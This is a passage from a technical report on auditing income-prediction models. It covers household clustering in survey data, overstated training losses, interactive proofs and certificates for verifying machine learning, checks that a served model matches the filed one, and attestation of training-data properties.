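Opoku and Banahene made this calculation for all their candidates. The variance was between 1.0 and 2.8 times what independent draws would give. At the upper end, 2,800 census records give an estimate about as precise as one from 1,000 independent records. The researchers' bounds were still wider than the survey's own 95% margins in every case, so the verdicts didn't depend on this calculation. But this kind of standard error relies on a normal approximation and doesn't give SurVerify's guarantee for every sample size.

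### People who live together

The survey samples whole households, so its records are also not independent, and ignoring this can invalidate a test. Opoku and Banahene simulated an extreme case with 50 groups of 200 identical records. A 95% confidence interval calculated as if all 10,000 records were independent contained the true value only 9.75% of the time. When they instead calculated the interval from the 50 group averages, it contained the true value 99.65% of the time.

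The state audits used the same method, averaging the losses within each household and counting households instead of people. The Pennsylvania audit has 12,662 people in 7,677 households, so the number of independent units falls by about 40%, but the bounds for the candidates that passed changed by at most 0.0013. Averaging this way gives every household equal weight, so a person who lives alone counts as much as a family of workers. An auditor making a claim about workers would have to correct for this.

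Splitting the file by sex also puts many wives in the training sample and their husbands in the audit sample, so the two samples are not independent. Opoku and Banahene avoid this by assigning whole households to either training or audit. Basu and colleagues don't mention households. The effect on their results is probably small, but they could have removed it without any drawback.

### Beyond one split by sex

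A developer who trained only on women is more likely to claim a sample of all workers than a sample of men, and that claim is harder to test. Suppose men are half of all workers, and the reference model fits each sex as well as a separate model would. The women in the audit sample then add nothing to the squared distance, which halves to about 0.013, and the loss gap halves to about 0.018. At the settings of the census runs, the tolerance at which SurVerify accepts half the time would fall from 0.0125 to about 0.006, and its maximum sample at that tolerance would rise from 35,000 records to about 152,000.

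Smaller imbalances would be even harder to detect. If women made up 90% of a large training sample, a linear model with a column for sex could still estimate the average difference in pay between men and women quite well. Unless education, age or other inputs affected men's and women's incomes very differently, the distance would mostly disappear, and SurVerify would rightly accept the model's fit despite the imbalance. An evaluation that varied the share of women, as Juarez and colleagues did for their own method, would show how large the imbalance must be for SurVerify to detect it.

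The 255 datasets of Ding and colleagues make it easy to construct other false claims. A developer might train on Texas data and claim national data, or train on 2014 data and claim 2018 data. These cases would differ in distance and noise floor, so they would test the assumption of equal floors, which a single split can't do. For each pair of populations, the evaluation should report the training loss, the loss on the claimed population, the loss of a model fitted to that population, and the verdict.

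Further tests should also vary the number of inputs. Basu and colleagues used 50 inputs in every synthetic run and the same variables in every census run. They tested no kernel models, although the guarantee covers them. A model that gives each occupation its own weight would have hundreds of inputs, some of them nonzero for only a few workers. The training sample could then be too small even if the audit sample is large enough. Only experiments with different training sizes would show when this starts to cause wrong verdicts.

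## When the developer's figures or model cannot be trusted

In the census experiments, the same people fitted the models and ran the test, so nobody had a reason to misstate the training loss. An auditor of the income model, however, gets the training loss and the number of training records from the developer. The auditor also assumes that customers use the audited model and that the developer neither chose nor saw the audit sample. The error rates derived so far apply only if the developer's figures are accurate and both assumptions hold.

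### An overstated training loss

SurVerify subtracts the reported training loss from the loss on the audit sample. If the reported figure is too high by $u$, the gap comes out too small by $u$ on every sample. With equal noise floors, the expected gap is then $d^2-u$ instead of $d^2$, and every limit of the test moves up by $u$. For $\varepsilon=0.05$:

| Overstatement $u$ | Squared distance at which about half of models pass | Rejection guaranteed only above |
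|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Suppose the true training loss is 0.10 and the model's loss on the claimed population is 0.40. The gap is 0.30, so the model fails. If the developer instead reports a training loss of 0.26, the gap shrinks to 0.14 and the model passes. The developer can overstate the loss by accident, for example by reporting the loss on held-out records or forgetting to clip the incomes first. A figure that is too low makes rejection more likely, which hurts only the developer, so the auditor mainly has to guard against figures that are too high.

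An auditor without the training sample can't recompute the loss, but can still put a ceiling on the reported figure. The noise floor is the smallest expected loss in the class, so for any model $g$ in the class,

$$\nu^*\le L^*(g).$$

The auditor fits some $g$ to part of the audit sample and measures its loss on the rest. If that loss is 0.12, the noise floor is at most 0.12, apart from sampling error, so the auditor uses 0.12 as a ceiling and replaces any higher reported figure with it. In the example, the gap becomes 0.28 and the model fails again. The ceiling doesn't change the result for an honest developer if the training and audit populations have the same noise floor, because an accurate training loss is already below it. The ceiling also corrects the earlier case of the model trained on sales staff, whose training loss of 0.30 was accurate but came from a noisier population.

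If the reported training loss has a ceiling, a developer who overstates it can hide at most the excess loss of $g$. Some tests, such as refitting the model or comparing workers' remainders in pairs, don't use the reported loss at all.

### Showing that no better model exists

A ceiling shows that some model does at least this well. To judge $f_S$, the auditor also needs evidence that no model in the class does much better. A reported training loss amounts to an unsupported claim that none does.

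Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, asked how a developer could support it. In their framework, PAC verification (for "probably approximately correct"), a prover with plenty of data proposes a model, and a verifier with few records accepts or rejects it after an exchange of messages. The verifier doesn't trust the prover. A protocol has to meet two conditions for every distribution $D^*$:

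- **Completeness.** If the prover is honest, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the verifier accepts a model $f$ with $L^*(f)\le\min_{g\in\mathcal F}L^*(g)+\varepsilon$.
- **Soundness.** Whatever the prover does, and however much computing power it has, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the verifier either rejects or ends up with a model that satisfies the same inequality.

For squared error and a convex class, if the excess loss is at most $\varepsilon$, the squared functional distance is also at most $\varepsilon$. A sound protocol would therefore establish fit without relying on the developer's figures.

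Measuring one model's loss is easy, but as Goldwasser and colleagues note, a model that is wrong 15% of the time could be excellent or very poor compared with the rest of its class. Shafer (2026), in the slides *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, gives the example of a buyer offered a model with 80% accuracy for a million dollars. The buyer can't tell from the accuracy whether a better model was available. The accuracy would be enough to judge the model if the buyer knew that some model in the class makes almost no errors, but nobody can assume that when predicting incomes.

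### A certificate of loss

The simplest protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues concerns rules with a single cut-off. Suppose the task is to predict whether a worker earns more than 50,000 dollars, and each rule in the class says yes to everyone with at least $t$ years of schooling. The prover sends a proposed cut-off, its claimed loss, and a certificate of loss, which consists of two points $a\le b$ and a number $\ell$. The verifier then uses the audit sample to estimate

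1. how often the proposed cut-off is wrong,
2. the share of all workers who have less than $a$ years of schooling and earn more than 50,000 dollars,
3. the share who have at least $b$ years and earn less.

If the second and third figures are both close to $\ell$, no rule in the class can have a loss much below $\ell$. This is because a cut-off at or above $a$ misclassifies every high earner below $a$, and a cut-off below $a$ misclassifies every low earner at or above $b$.

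Suppose $a=b=12$, both shares are 10%, and the proposed cut-off of 12 years is wrong for 20% of workers. The verifier then knows that every cut-off is wrong for at least 10% of workers. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 5,100 records are enough for all three estimates to be within two percentage points of their true values with 90% probability.

The certificate leaves a gap between 10% and 20%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the best cut-off has loss $\ell$, there is always a certificate for $\ell/2$, but they can't guarantee one for anything higher. This protocol therefore guarantees only a loss at most about twice that of the best cut-off.

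With a single cut-off, the verifier would need about as many records to find the best rule without the prover. The prover saves records in richer classes, such as rules with a separate cut-off for each of $v$ occupations. The prover sends one certificate per occupation, and the verifier tests whether the errors are distributed over all the groups as the prover says, rather than checking each certificate separately. This takes on the order of $\sqrt v$ records, ignoring logarithmic factors, while learning the rules takes on the order of $v$. Learning rules with up to twice the best loss still takes about $v$ records, as does estimating the best loss without a prover.

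### How much a prover can save

Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a class of models for which a verifier needs as many records as a learner, up to a logarithmic factor, if the accepted model must belong to the class.

Let $v$ be the VC dimension of a class, which for the rules above is the number of cut-offs. Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, proved that for every class, a verifier who must be right for all distributions needs on the order of $\sqrt v/\varepsilon^2$ records. Learning takes on the order of $v/\varepsilon^2$ records, so a prover can reduce the dependence on $v$ to a square root at best. The proof uses $v$ equally common kinds of worker whose labels are either fair coin tosses or slightly predictable. The verifier can't tell the two cases apart without enough repeated draws of the same kind.

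They also found a protocol that comes close to this limit and avoids the factor of two. It applies to rules that return yes inside any of $v$ intervals. The prover sends a histogram of the population with about $v/\varepsilon$ bins, and the verifier tests whether the audit sample fits it, using on the order of $\sqrt v/\varepsilon^{2.5}$ records. Bun and colleagues later reduced this to $\sqrt v/\varepsilon^2$, which matches the limit. In the protocol of Mutreja and Shafer, the verifier saves records but the honest prover needs on the order of $v^2/\varepsilon^4$, ignoring logarithms, which is far more than it takes to learn a good rule.

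*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the honest prover may have unlimited resources, the number of labelled examples needed can fall much further, to a constant, for any class of yes/no rules. But the result assumes that a fixed function determines every label. It doesn't help with incomes, because two workers with the same recorded facts often earn different amounts.

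The lower bound from 2026 concerns testable verification, a version of the problem in which the honest prover has to succeed only if the inputs follow a named distribution, such as one published by a statistical office. The verifier must still avoid accepting a bad model under any distribution. Bun and colleagues state the bound in terms of the Rademacher complexity $\mathcal R_m$. If $\mathcal R_m>4\varepsilon$ for some $m$ that is at least a constant times $1/\varepsilon^4$, and the permitted error probability is small enough, every such protocol needs on the order of $\sqrt m$ records.

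For a class whose complexity decreases as $\sqrt{v/m}$, the condition holds up to about $m=v/(16\varepsilon^2)$. The bound is then of order $\sqrt v/\varepsilon$, and it applies only if $v$ is at least of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. This bound is weaker than the one for all distributions by a factor of $1/\varepsilon$, so knowing the input distribution may make verification easier, though nobody yet knows by how much in general.

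All these protocols are for yes/no rules. For a linear regression, the auditor hardly needs a prover, because refitting the model or estimating the noise floor directly is often easy enough. A prover is more useful for complicated classes that have no such shortcut.

### Certificates that every buyer can check

A developer with thousands of customers won't want to answer a new set of questions from each one. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) removes the need for this exchange. The developer publishes the model and a certificate once, and each customer checks both against records from their own population.

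The method covers training procedures that use the data only through averages. In gradient descent, for example, each step computes the average slope of the loss at the current weights, and the result determines which average is computed next. Because of this dependence, a learner who reuses the same records can overfit to them. The best known methods need on the order of $\sqrt q/\tau^2$ records, up to logarithmic factors, to estimate $q$ such averages to within $\tau$.

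The certificate is the list of answers. A buyer who reruns the procedure with the published answers learns all $q$ questions before looking at any records. The buyer can then check every answer on one sample, whose size is of order $\ln(q)/\tau^2$. For averages of quantities between 0 and 1, with $\tau=0.05$ and a 10% chance of error, Hoeffding's inequality gives 1,520 records for 100 questions and 2,441 for 10,000.

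If the answers match, the buyer can rely on the model as if they had run the training procedure on their own population. This holds wherever the developer's data came from, so the certificate supports the claim that the model fits the buyer's population but doesn't show what data the developer used. The result is simplest for deterministic procedures. For randomised ones, Ngo and Kim need a cryptographic assumption and a limit on how many times the procedure draws fresh random numbers.

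This helps little with ordinary least squares. With ten inputs and no intercept, the fit depends on the averages of 65 products, 55 of two inputs and ten of an input and income. A learner knows from the start which averages to estimate, so it needs no more records than a verifier.

Mutreja and Shafer had already proposed comparing a model with what a named algorithm would achieve, rather than with the best model in its class. This is fairer to a developer who trained exactly as promised, but with a method that doesn't reach the optimum.

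### Is the served model the audited one?

An audit of a filed copy is useful to customers only if they receive predictions from the same model. Gao and colleagues tested for this in language models by drawing outputs from the service and from the reference copy, then checking whether outputs from different sources resembled each other less than outputs from the same source. They measured resemblance by counting the positions at which two texts had the same token (a word or part of a word). To see how large a difference arises by chance, they repeated the comparison many times with both samples from the reference copy.

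In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten outputs per prompt, this test detected altered models with a median probability of 77.4% at a false alarm rate of 5%. The alterations were watermarks and several kinds of reduced numerical precision. The test was much less likely to detect the mildest reduction in precision, to 16-bit numbers.

For regression models, a single difference in predictions larger than rounding error proves that the served model isn't the filed one. If the two models' predictions differ for 1% of workers, 299 random queries will find at least one such worker with 95% probability, and 2,995 queries are needed if they differ for 0.1%. If both models are known to be linear in ten inputs, eleven suitably varied workers are enough, since their predictions determine the ten weights and the intercept. An auditor who accepts small differences can instead compare the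 average squared difference with a tolerance, as in situation (a).

The choice of queries matters as much as their number. *Trust from afar* (2026) tested altered versions of the language model GPT-2 and found that detection depended mainly on the kind of query and less on the kind of alteration. For the income model, the auditor should therefore draw queries from the whole claimed population and add more for rare groups.

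Comparing outputs cannot show which model answers other people at other times. *Trust from afar* proposes that the developer commit to a model by publishing a kind of cryptographic fingerprint of it. The developer then supplies a zero-knowledge proof with each answer, which shows, without revealing the model, that the committed model produced the answer. A simpler safeguard is to collect predictions that ordinary customers have received and run the same inputs through the filed copy. This covers only past answers, but it doesn't need the developer's cooperation.

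### Records the developer has not seen

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies how an auditor's prior knowledge can help when the answers given during an audit may differ from those users get. In the paper's setting, a regulator tests whether a classifier gives positive predictions at the same rate for two groups. The regulator sends all queries at once, then checks whether the answers are fair and whether they are plausible for an honest model. The second check requires prior knowledge, in the form of a set of models the regulator would find plausible.

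The paper first shows that this knowledge has to stay private, because if the platform knows the set and the set contains a fair model, the platform can always give answers that pass both checks. The paper then considers a regulator who has a private set of labelled records and finds a model plausible if its loss on those records is below a threshold. The chance of detecting altered answers depends on how unfair the regulator's labels are compared with that threshold. If the labels are perfectly fair, the chance is zero. By the paper's geometric argument, if the labels' distance from perfect fairness is a tenth of the threshold, the chance is about 20% with 100 queries and 98% with 1,000.

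These figures depend on strong assumptions: an honest model always counts as plausible, the platform makes the smallest change that achieves fairness, and every plausible model is equally likely. The last assumption is used only because we don't know which models are more likely, so the percentages are better read as a guide to what matters than as error rates.

An audit of squared error is less exposed to manipulation than an audit of fairness, because the auditor compares each prediction with an income that the developer doesn't know. This protection requires private records. The census file of Ding and colleagues is public, and a developer may have trained on it in good faith, so it suits research on audits better than a real audit. The auditor should collect new records after the developer has filed the model, the training loss and the number of training records. If the auditor can run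 the filed copy, the developer doesn't need to see even the inputs.

### Updates after the audit

Developers retrain their models, and an audit result for last year's model may not hold for this year's. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, let the developer announce in advance the class of models an update may come from. The current model can be of any type, and the auditor has a random sample labelled by it. The auditor must estimate a property of the current model and find the permitted updates that preserve that property.

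They distinguish weak auditing, which requires finding one permitted model with nearly the same value of the property, from strong auditing, which requires finding all of them. The main property they study is statistical parity, the difference between two groups in how often the model gives a positive prediction. Both goals are achievable for any finite class of updates. For infinite classes, the number of records needed for weak auditing depends on a new measure, the SP dimension, which describes how freely the class can vary that difference. Strong auditing is impossible for classes with an infinite VC dimension. The framework extends to prediction error and to the change in error between two populations, which is closer to the income audit.

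The guarantee holds only if the developer keeps to the announced class and the population stays the same. It also covers only the chosen property, so an update can preserve statistical parity and still predict incomes badly.

For functional distance, the triangle inequality gives a simpler rule. Suppose an audit with $\varepsilon=0.01$ has ruled out distances above $\sqrt{0.05}\approx0.224$, and an update $f'$ differs from the audited model by 0.05 in root mean square. Then

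$$\mathrm{dist}_{D^*}(f',f^*)\le0.05+0.224=0.274 .$$

The auditor can measure the 0.05 on unlabelled records, without another audit of incomes. But small updates add up, and after four the bound is 0.424, so the auditor should compare each new version with the model that passed the audit rather than with the previous version.

### What attestation adds

A test of fit can't settle a claim about how the model was trained, so the auditor needs evidence from the training process. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) presents ways for a developer to prove a fact about the training data, such as the share of women, without disclosing the records.

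In one method, similar to the shadow models of Juarez and colleagues, the verifier trains many models on data with and without the required share of women, then trains a classifier to tell the models apart by their weights. This takes fairly little computation, but the error rates can be too high for the results to be reliable. A cryptographic method splits each training record into two parts that look random on their own and sends one part to each of two servers. Together the servers compute the share of women and train the model, without revealing the data to either one. The verifier receives the share and the trained model, and checks that this model's outputs agree with those of the developer's model.

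Because the cryptographic method takes more computation than the statistical test, Duddu and colleagues combine them. If the verifier sets the test to accept wrongly at most 5% of the time, developers who fail can request the cryptographic check. If the verifier instead limits wrong rejections to 5%, it uses the cryptographic method to spot-check some of the developers who passed.

The cryptographic result holds only if the two servers follow the protocol and don't share what they receive. It also covers only the property the verifier asked about, so a training sample can have the right share of women and still come entirely from one online panel. The servers can't check whether the submitted records describe real workers accurately. Goldwasser and colleagues similarly note that a developer can prove it carried out a computation correctly and still have a poor model, because of the data or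 because the training method worked badly. An auditor who has attested the share of women still needs fresh records from the claimed population to find out how well the model fits it.
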